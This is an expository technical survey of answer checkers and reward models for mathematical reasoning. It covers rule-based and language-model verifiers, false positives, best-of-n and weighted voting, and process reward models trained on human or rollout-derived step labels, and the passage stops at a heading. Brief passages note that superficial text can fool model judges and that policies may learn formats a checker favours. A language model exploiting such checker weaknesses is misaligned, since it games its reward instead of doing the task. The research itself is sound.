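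Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers fail. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected 8,000 solutions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each final answer matched the known one. On a sample of 1,000 judgments, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators. The researchers then ran three checkers on the solutions from their strongest policy. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right (their precision), but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average (their recall). On one of the more challenging sets, recall fell to 78%. Recall was also lower for stronger policies, which the researchers attribute to the complex problems that only those policies solve.

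In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the rejected answers instead. They had a 7-billion-parameter policy write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems. A checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 solutions that contained a properly boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected solutions, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all solutions. The 87,000 make up under 9% of the million or so solutions written. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

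The share of rejected answers that are correct varies a lot with the checker and the problems. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' data, it was about 17% for Math-Verify, judging by the precision of a random-guessing baseline.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can also do the comparison. It reads the known answer and the solution, often with the problem, and decides whether the two answers agree. It can convert units or rearrange a formula without a rule written for it, but it accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model accepted 59% of the right ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. The best model trained for this task accepted 86% of the right ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. Huang, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend applying the rules first and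 having a model judge only the answers they reject, in areas where rules miss too many right answers. With a small general-purpose model as the judge, this raised recall by about 3 percentage points and kept precision above 98%.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested rules and model judges on the same items in *VerifyBench*. They gathered problems from 41 sources and had 22 language models answer 8,000 of them. At least two people labelled each selected solution, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 problems, 250 for each of four answer types, and each problem has one right and one wrong solution. About 55% of the 2,000 items are mathematics, and the rest are logic and general reasoning. The table gives the percentage of items that each checker judged correctly.

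| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 83.6 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 |

Math-Verify's results for multiple choice and text are oddly low. A checker that rejected everything would score 50% on this balanced set, so strictness alone can't explain 8.6%. Perhaps answers the program couldn't parse were counted as errors whatever their label. The results for numbers and expressions are more relevant to mathematics. On those, a small language model did worse than the rules and a large one did better. Language models also judge answers much more accurately when they are given the known answer. Without it, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90% to 74%.

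A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 72.6%, but 709 of the solutions are wrong, so rejecting every solution would have scored 70.9%. Because the cases were chosen to be difficult, these results don't show how often judges fail in ordinary use. They do suggest which way judges err, because Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers, whereas rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right ones.

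Superficial text unrelated to the answer can also fool a model judge. One judge that Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained became more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a flawed solution with a correct final answer. The problem asks for the whole number b in ∛2 = 1 + 1/(b + …), where the dots stand for a further fraction between 0 and 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly works out that b is the whole part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but then evaluates this sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847. Both numbers have a whole part of 3, so an answer checker marks the solution right.

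In another example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answers an AIME problem in seven steps with headings, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it. None of the steps contains a calculation, but the solution ends with the right number.

Wang and colleagues had people read solutions that an answer checker had marked right. A solution counted as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misapplied a theorem, relied on an unjustified assumption, miscalculated or misread a concept. Because skipped steps count, some of these solutions may be incomplete rather than wrong. The false positive rate, as a share of the solutions with right answers, rose with the difficulty of the problem set. It was also higher on AIME problems for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics, and a specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter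 Llama. A single rate for "mathematics" would therefore mean little. (For GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues measured a similar quantity, which they called trace error.)

Checking for false positives on a large scale is difficult. Wang and colleagues used only 90 to 100 problems from each of three sources for their human evaluation, and didn't test models that reason at length before answering. They also assembled 453 human-checked solutions to see whether language models could find the false positives, and even GPT-4o did poorly.

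Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, tested newer models on 150 problems. They listed the intermediate claims that a correct solution to each problem needs, and a language model judged the steps of each solution against them. The best score for final answers was 5.8 out of 10, while scores that combined answers with reasoning averaged 4.36 and reached at most 5.14. The difference isn't a false positive rate, because reasoning makes up 70% of the combined score, which also deducts points for early errors and for having more or fewer steps than the reference solution. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.64). The results support the claim that scores based on answers can overstate a model's ability, but they don't show by how much.

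### False positives under repeated sampling

More sampling doesn't remove false positives. Wang and colleagues tested best-of-n, weighted voting, a form of beam search, and MCTS, with up to 256 samples. Accuracy generally rose with n, whether judged by an answer checker or a person, but the gap between the two remained at every n.

Coverage was affected most, because a problem counts as solved if a lucky answer turns up even once. A policy that guessed blindly on AIME would be right one time in 1,000, but with 256 guesses per problem it would "solve" 23% of the problems. FrontierMath's designers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics, but at 1% a policy would guess the right answer within 256 attempts 92% of the time. Some problems are easier to guess than their designers intended. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge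 advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes the FrontierMath paper on one problem where a few simple simulations were enough for an accurate guess.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on AIME problems, coverage, which is read as the upper limit for a reward model, was far above best-of-n accuracy when only an answer checker marked the solutions. The difference was much smaller when people also checked the reasoning. Some of the apparent room for improvement therefore consists of solutions that a good judge of reasoning ought to reject.

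### What the faults do to a preference pair

If the answer key is correct, an answer checker ranks a wrong solution above a right one to the same problem only when it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. If it accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent, it orders 85.1% of such pairs correctly, reverses 0.14% and leaves the rest unranked. About one in 600 of the pairs it ranks is reversed. For comparison, InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other on about one pair in four.

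Most of the damage takes other forms. If solution B had given its answer as "half a dozen" and the checker had rejected it, the data would lose the four pairs in which B is preferred to a wrong solution and gain a pair in which A is preferred to B, although both are correct. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour formats the checker can read.

If the checker had rejected A as well, the problem would have yielded no preferences. Xu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a policy on difficult problems with eight solutions each. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight solutions to 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. Hard problems are most at risk because, when only one solution in eight is right, wrongly rejecting it leaves no preferences to learn from.

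Accepting wrong answers also does more harm on hard problems, just as it did with the accept-or-reject scorer.

False positives, by contrast, produce preferences that are correct by definition, so they do no harm to an experimenter who counts only right answers. But someone who wants sound reasoning would probably rank solution C, which goes wrong only in the last division, above a solution that guesses 6, and the correctness label reverses that order. Step labels derived from rollouts have the same flaw, and proof problems need a different kind of grading.

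### How much noise is tolerable

Random labeling errors don't necessarily change how a reward model ranks solutions. If a checker rejects a random 14% of right answers, a reward model trained on enough of its labels will predict 0.86p for a solution whose true probability of being right is p. Every prediction shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and best-of-n returns the same solution. The noise only increases the amount of training data needed.

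However, the mistakes these audits found depended on how the policy wrote the answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer given as a plain number but only half of those given in words. A solution with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.4 if its answer is in words, which is lower than the 0.5 for a solution that has a 50% chance of being right and gives a plain number.

The most relevant measurements of how missed right answers affect training come from policies rather than reward models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a checker's verdicts as the reward. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with Math-Verify and to 57.3 with the hybrid checker. Math-Verify missed more right answers, but training with it still produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points gained with the hybrid checker.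 On a set of general science problems, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of right answers, yet the difference in score between training with the two checkers was surprisingly small, at 3.6 points.

The penalty may be larger where answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) concludes that a strong model judge is highly important when the training data is harder to verify. Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected, which improved results by up to 10% on a benchmark they built from hard-to-verify answers.

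More data can't compensate for faults in a test set. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of problems, a reward model that always picks a correct solution will score only 95%, however many samples it can choose from. A reward model that scores higher must be picking some wrong solutions that match the key's errors.

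## Experiments on choosing among complete solutions

In the simplest experiment on a reward model, researchers keep the policy fixed, run best-of-n on a set of test problems and count the correct final answers. Three studies, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, established this design.

### A separate scorer for GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models of several sizes, mainly 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For their baseline, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on GSM8K's worked solutions and had it write one low-temperature solution per test problem. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, by a naive extrapolation, a model would have needed 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test problems.

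For the alternative, they fine-tuned a policy for only two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and trained a reward model to predict which solutions reached the right answer. They kept the policy's training short because more passes sharply reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, even though single-attempt accuracy kept rising. The policy grew overconfident and its solutions became less varied. At test time, the policy wrote 100 solutions and the reward model picked one.

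With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that adding a reward model improves performance as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. That claim compares parameters, not computation. If the computation per token is proportional to model size, writing 100 solutions with the small policy and scoring them with the reward model takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model. With few training problems, the reward model didn't help, probably because it memorised right answers before it had learned anything general about correct reasoning.

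Cobbe and colleagues compared a solution-level reward model, which makes one prediction at the end of the solution, with a token-level model, which predicts after every token whether the solution will turn out right. The token-level model therefore estimates value in the sense used above. It learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, and it was still improving when the solution-level model had begun to overfit. They suspected that judging every point in a solution makes a model rely more on the reasoning and less on memorised answers. But dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, brought the solution-level model to about the same accuracy, so much of the token-level model's advantage may have come from overfitting less.

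A large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. Cobbe and colleagues took the success of small reward models as a hint that these models rely on coarse heuristics and don't check solutions thoroughly. They may be right, but a larger policy also writes more correct solutions, which makes the choice easier for any scorer.

Accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter models rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, as the theory predicts when a scorer badly overrates a few solutions. Voting among the top-ranked solutions worked better than taking the top one. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

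### Right answers and sound steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked whether labeling the steps as well as the answer helps. They again used GSM8K, sampling 96 solutions per test problem from a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

Their outcome reward model made a prediction after each step and was trained at every step to predict whether the finished solution reached the right answer. For the process reward model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach a correct solution. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct and the rest incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because this dataset was small, the process reward model started from the parameters of the trained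 outcome reward model.

The table shows the results for a policy fine-tuned on GSM8K's worked solutions.

| Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Each reward model removed about a third of the wrong answers that remained after voting. The two reward models differed by about nine problems out of 1,319, too few to say that one is better.

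Trace error is the share of solutions with right final answers that contain at least one wrong step. It has to be measured by hand, so annotators read 200 solutions with right answers for each system. In one example, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day and doubled that to get 12, but in between it made the meaningless statement that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day".

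Annotators often disagreed about such cases. The 11.4% for majority voting is an average over raters. It would be 4.8% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 18.0% if one rater was enough. For the outcome reward model, the figures are 0.6% and 8.3%, so it does better than voting by either measure. The gap between the two reward models is again too small to interpret.

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well on trace error, given that it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues found a similar result when they looked at final steps alone, so the difficulty of predicting a solution's outcome from its early steps does not seem to explain the gap. They suggest that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can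 work out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% of all problems to 2.7% of those it still answered. This implies that about 160 of the 186 wrong answers were in the low-scoring group. This reward model's scores were therefore informative across problems as well as among solutions to the same problem.

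### Training on final answers alone

Uesato and colleagues also trained policies by repeatedly sampling solutions and fine-tuning on those with the right answer. One policy started with only five worked examples in its prompt. After this training, it gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time with majority voting, close to the 22.3% for the policy trained to imitate human solutions. But its trace error was 19.8%, and still 12.4% when an outcome reward model chose among its solutions. The filter keeps every solution with a right answer, even if the reasoning is bad, so the policy also learns to imitate bad reasoning.

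Training directly on final answers gave a trace error of 12.4% at best. Replacing the filtered solutions in training with those an outcome reward model scored highest reduced it to 5.5%. The paper concludes that low trace error requires step-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

That figure holds only for policies that started from the prompt. A policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when its solutions were selected with an outcome reward model. The best system in the study, at 3.4%, also started from human solutions and used an outcome reward model both in training and for the final selection. Starting from human-written reasoning seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of reward. These figures are all rough because the raters disagreed, and the range for the 12.4% figure is 2.1% to 22.8%.

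### Reward-weighted voting

Cobbe and colleagues mostly used plain best-of-n, but Uesato and colleagues used weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions with the same final answer. Their version then returns the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. Suppose a reward model gives Beth's solutions A and B, which both end in 6, scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and gives the incorrect solution C, which ends in 5, a score of 0.7. Best-of-n returns C. Weighted voting returns A, because the total is 0.9 for 6 and 0.7 for 5.

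On GSM8K, this lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with best-of-n, and by slightly more for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The method works only where a program can tell whether two final answers are the same, which excludes proofs and most open-ended writing.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) has a theorem about voting as the number of samples grows without limit. Informally, weighted voting ends up more accurate than plain voting if the reward model is better than random, meaning that it gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Weighted voting also did consistently better in the paper's experiments.

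The informal version can fail on individual problems. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35% of the time and scattered other wrong answers the remaining 25%, and the reward model's average scores for these are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Wrong solutions then average 0.51, below the 0.6 for right ones, so the reward model is better than random. Plain voting picks the right answer, but weighted voting picks the common wrong one, which gets 0.28 (0.35 × 0.8) against 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6) for the right one.

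### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues revisited the comparison in 2023 with a much stronger policy built on GPT-4, the harder MATH dataset, and far more human labels. Their labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative step. A neutral step might be technically valid but misleading or a poor idea.

Stopping at the first mistake keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right and that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where the first mistake is. Stopping there also keeps the work manageable, because anyone judging a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. The labellers had the final answers but not the reference solutions, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. Before starting,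 each had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions are wrong because the researchers mainly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but had a high score from the current process reward model. They chose these because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labelling took ten rounds, and they retrained the model between rounds.

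Such a lopsided dataset would have suited an outcome reward model poorly, so the researchers trained that model on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as much data. For the test, the policy wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting.

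The process reward model chose correct solutions to 29 more problems than the outcome reward model, which did so for 14 more than voting. The process reward model led at every n, by a margin that grew as n increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate with more samples, while the process reward model's accuracy stayed steady. Weighted voting with the process reward model brought no noticeable gain, perhaps because the model gave few inflated scores for a vote to correct. The rule for combining step scores also made little difference, with results between 77.4% and 78.2% for products and minimums and for both ways of counting neutral steps.

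### The small-scale comparison

The large experiment compared the best reward model that Lightman and colleagues could train with each method, so the training sets differed in size, difficulty and share of wrong solutions. A fair comparison requires the same solutions with different labels, but collecting enough human labels was too expensive. They therefore trained small reward models on the judgments of their large process reward model instead. The small models were built on base models pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4.

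They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large model labelled the steps up to the first mistake.
- The large model gave one verdict per solution, which was "correct" if it found no step more than 20% likely to be wrong.
- An answer checker gave one verdict per solution.

The reward models trained on step labels performed best at every training set size, as measured by best-of-500. Those trained on the large model's verdicts also did noticeably better than those trained on the answer checker's. The answer checker accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the large model can reject many of these. The experiment thus separates two benefits of step labels, checking the reasoning and locating the mistake, that the large comparison had combined.

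Lightman and colleagues think that MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives and that the large model's verdicts are therefore the fairer baseline, but they leave the choice to the reader. For anyone interested in how people actually make correctness preferences, the answer checker is surely the relevant baseline, and step labels have a larger advantage over it.

They used the same set-up to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they chose to label, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. They fitted lines to accuracy against the amount of data and estimated from the slopes that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

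That estimate is somewhat uncertain, since the largest of the chosen sets fell slightly below its trend line. This may be because choosing 200 solutions out of 1,000 leaves less room to be selective. Retraining the small reward model between rounds, as in the collection of PRM800K, was unstable and brought no improvement.

### A test on newer exams

GPT-4 may have seen some MATH problems during pretraining. To check the results on problems it could not have seen, Lightman and colleagues used questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC 10 and 12, two high-school math contests. They sampled 100 solutions per problem. The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234.

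| Exam | Problems | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model came first on every exam, including two outside mathematics. The outcome reward model did slightly better than voting overall, but only because of the AMC problems, where the right answer was often among the sampled solutions without being the most common. It lost to voting on all three AP exams. Those exams had only 45 or 60 problems each, and in physics it lost by only two problems. Still, a reward model that clearly beats voting on hard contest problems can evidently do worse than voting on easier or less familiar ones.

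### Why the 2022 and 2023 results differ

Uesato and colleagues found that step labels made almost no difference to final answers, but Lightman and colleagues found a large difference. Lightman and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the amount of data. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers about 48 times as many solutions as the 1,560 in the earlier study. In the small-scale experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions was about as good as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions, which is the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made.

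The problems probably matter as well. On GSM8K, a wrong step usually ruins the answer, and the outcome reward model already agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, which left little for step labels to add. Most solutions to a hard MATH problem contain an error, so marking another solution wrong adds very little information, but identifying its first wrong step is useful. Neither study varied the problem set and the number of step labels separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

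The two studies don't conflict about trace error, because Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers.

### The gap between coverage and selection

Given enough samples, even a weak policy solves most problems at least once. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often selection methods pick a correct solution from the samples. They drew 10,000 solutions per problem from two Llama 3 models, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, and compared majority voting, best-of-n and reward-weighted voting. Their reward model was ArmoRM, which ranked highly on the reasoning section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

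For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the most that any of the three selection methods improved was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem. All three levelled off at around 100 samples.

Voting was bound to level off, but the reward model's failure needs more explanation. On GSM8K, a better reward model would have had good solutions to find. To check whether right answers were lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with right answers, all by the smaller model on GSM8K. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. Even on the problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. That was the only GSM8K problem on which the larger model never matched the key in 10,000 attempts.

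They didn't repeat the check on MATH, where there is more reason for doubt. Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Such a small model is unlikely to have reasoned its way through more than half of a set of competition problems, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses.

Brown and colleagues conclude that reward models in general fail to scale with the number of samples, but their experiment supports this only for one off-the-shelf reward model. Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of solutions from the same policy it later judged, and its lead over voting was still growing well beyond 100 samples.

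### Majority voting and stronger policies

As policies improve, the right answer is more often the most common one, so voting gets better without a trained reward model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced a new way to train process reward models from final answers in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, and their experiments also provide a useful comparison. They trained their model and five earlier types on the same public dataset, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested all six on MATH-500 with solutions from three policies. The table gives accuracy with 64 samples per problem.

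| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Five earlier types, worst to best | 17.2–33.6% | 57.4–66.4% | 68.4–70.4% |
| Earlier types that beat voting | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | none |
| New type | 35.4% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

The new type's lead over voting shrinks from 12.6 points with the weakest policy to 4.6 with the middle one and 0.8 with the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, all five earlier types score below voting, but the margins are small. Out of 500 problems, the best of the five solves one fewer than voting and the worst solves 11 fewer, while the new type solves four more. It is safer to conclude that none of the six was clearly better than voting than that five were worse.

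The 2023 results suggest that reward models can remain useful even when the policy is strong. On the same 500 problems, majority voting scored 69.6% for the GPT-4 policy of Lightman and colleagues and 70.6% for the Qwen2.5-7B policy used by Jia and colleagues. A process reward model added 8.6 points to the GPT-4 score, while the best one tested with Qwen2.5-7B added 0.8. Voting was about equally strong in both studies, so something other than its strength must explain the difference. Lightman and colleagues had human step labels, a much larger reward model, training solutions from the policy under test, and 1,860 samples, compared with 64 for Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach still lags behind reward models trained on human step labels. They also tested their reward models only with best-of-n, and a weighted vote might have done better than either best-of-n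 or majority voting.

Majority voting isn't always a strong baseline. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, and agreement among the samples didn't predict whether the answer was correct. For these models, the right answer was often not the most common one, as on the 2023 AMC problems.

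A reward model usually has less room to improve on voting when the policy reasons at length before answering. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open models of this kind 150 problems from recent contests, including AIME 2026. Voting over 16 solutions was right 78.4% of the time on average, and coverage was 87.7%, so a perfect reward model could have added at most 9.3 points. It could have added more than 40 in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, though that experiment used 100 samples. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 solutions in only 43% of cases.

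Ma and Zhang didn't train a reward model, but they tried several other ways to correct the vote. When a policy judged its own five most common answers, accepting its judgment only under a strict rule gained 0.1 points. Using a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to choose among the weakest policy's answers gained 4.9 points on the test questions (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.9) but lost 1.1 on the development questions. The larger model received each problem along with the candidate answers, so it may partly have been solving the problems itself.

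Computer programs worked more consistently. Each policy wrote eight programs to calculate the answer. If at least six agreed on an answer different from the vote's, that answer replaced it. Over 100 cases, this corrected about 2.6 wrong answers and changed no right ones. Applying the same rule to eight more written solutions from the same policy almost never changed the vote. Programs can also produce an answer that none of the 16 solutions contained, which no method of choosing among those solutions can do.

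## Experiments on step labels made without people, and on reward models that reason in writing

People labeled the steps in PRM800K by reading tens of thousands of solutions line by line. An answer checker can't evaluate a single step directly, so most automatic step labels are based on whether solutions continued from that step reach the correct final answer.

### From a final answer to a step label

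A prefix is the part of a solution up to and including a given step. To label that step, a language model called the completer writes N rollouts that continue from the prefix, and an answer checker marks each rollout's final answer. If K of the answers are right, the step's soft label is K/N. Its hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Take the three first steps for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, whose values for a certain policy were 0.90, 0.38 and 0.10. With that policy as the completer, eight rollouts from each might come out like this:

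| First step | Is it correct? | Value | Right answers in 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pairs the numbers) | yes | 0.90 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| B (adds from the left) | yes | 0.38 | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| C (miscounts the pairs) | no | 0.10 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

The soft label is a noisy estimate of value. Its standard error for B is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 8), or 0.17, so a second batch of eight could easily give 0.25 or 0.5. About 4% of the time, B would get a lower soft label than C.

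The hard label is meant to record whether a step is correct, and here it is wrong about C. The chance that at least one rollout from C succeeds is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. More rollouts therefore bring the soft label closer to the true value but make a wrong step more likely to be labeled correct by the hard label. With fewer rollouts, a correct step from which the completer rarely succeeds is more likely to be labeled wrong.

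In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) saw this pattern when they compared such labels with their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four rollouts but became less accurate with more rollouts, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. Two simpler automatic methods, which matched steps against reference solutions, were about 75% accurate.

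The labels they used for training were probably somewhat less than 86% accurate, because they came from a 7-billion-parameter completer and larger completers gave better labels. The labels also became markedly worse when the researchers trained the completer without the problems that the 160 steps came from.

### What the first automatic labels achieved

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained process reward models on the hard labels and used the models to choose among 256 solutions per test problem, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 for three policies.

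| Method | LLaMA2-70B | LLemma-34B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 88.0 / 39.4 | 82.6 / 44.2 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 91.8 / 40.4 | 90.0 / 43.7 | 92.6 / 45.3 |
| Process reward model | 93.2 / 44.5 | 90.9 / 46.0 | 93.3 / 47.0 |
| Voting weighted by process reward model | 92.4 / 45.2 | 89.7 / 47.3 | 92.5 / 48.1 |

The process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500. This fits the earlier finding that step labels matter more on harder problems. Both kinds of model learned from the same answer key, so the step labels produced by rollouts must contain information from it that the outcome labels don't.

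On MATH, the automatic labels also worked better than the human labels of PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues say this is because their dataset was four times as large and because the PRM800K solutions came from a GPT-4 policy whose mistakes differ from those of the open models under test. The result therefore doesn't show that a rollout label is better than a human label on the same step.

### Finding the first error by halving

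Rollouts take a lot of compute, since running eight after each of 16 steps makes 128 for a single solution. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of rollouts with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error by repeatedly halving the section of the solution to be searched.

Suppose a 16-step solution has a wrong answer and first goes wrong in step 7. Eight rollouts from the end of step 8 all fail, so the search continues in the first half. Some of the eight rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the error comes later. Some from step 6 succeed and all from step 7 fail, which identifies step 7 as the first wrong step. The search used 32 rollouts, eight from each of the four steps tested.

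The search works only if a wrong prefix never leads to a right answer and a correct one sometimes does. If even one rollout from a wrong prefix reaches the right answer by luck, the search moves into the wrong half and doesn't return to the other. If the prefix ending in step 8 had a value of 0.10, this would happen 57% of the time. To limit such mistakes, Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too hard or too easy for the policy.

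OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts. Each one is a full solution, so the search can later look for the first error in it as well, and the results form a tree of prefixes. To decide which rollout to examine next, the method considers those with wrong answers and gives each a priority of

0.5^(1 − s) × 0.9^(length/500)

where s is the share of successful rollouts from the same prefix and length is in tokens. A 500-token failure from a prefix with s = 7/8 gets 0.83, and one from a prefix with s = 1/8 gets 0.49. The search thus prefers mistakes that the policy usually avoids, much as Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers convincing wrong solutions. A further term favours prefixes that the search has seldom visited.

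With the same computation, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. But labels from one tree overlap heavily, so the larger set must contain less than 75 times as much information. Luo and colleagues used a random tenth of the OmegaPRM labels.

They report that their method raised a Gemini Pro model from 51% to 69.4% on MATH-500. Most of that gain came from drawing 64 samples, since majority voting alone reached 67.2%, and the reward model added the other 2.2 points. Weighted voting reached 67.6% with a reward model trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with one trained on the Math-Shepherd data, which is no better than majority voting.

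### What rollouts measure

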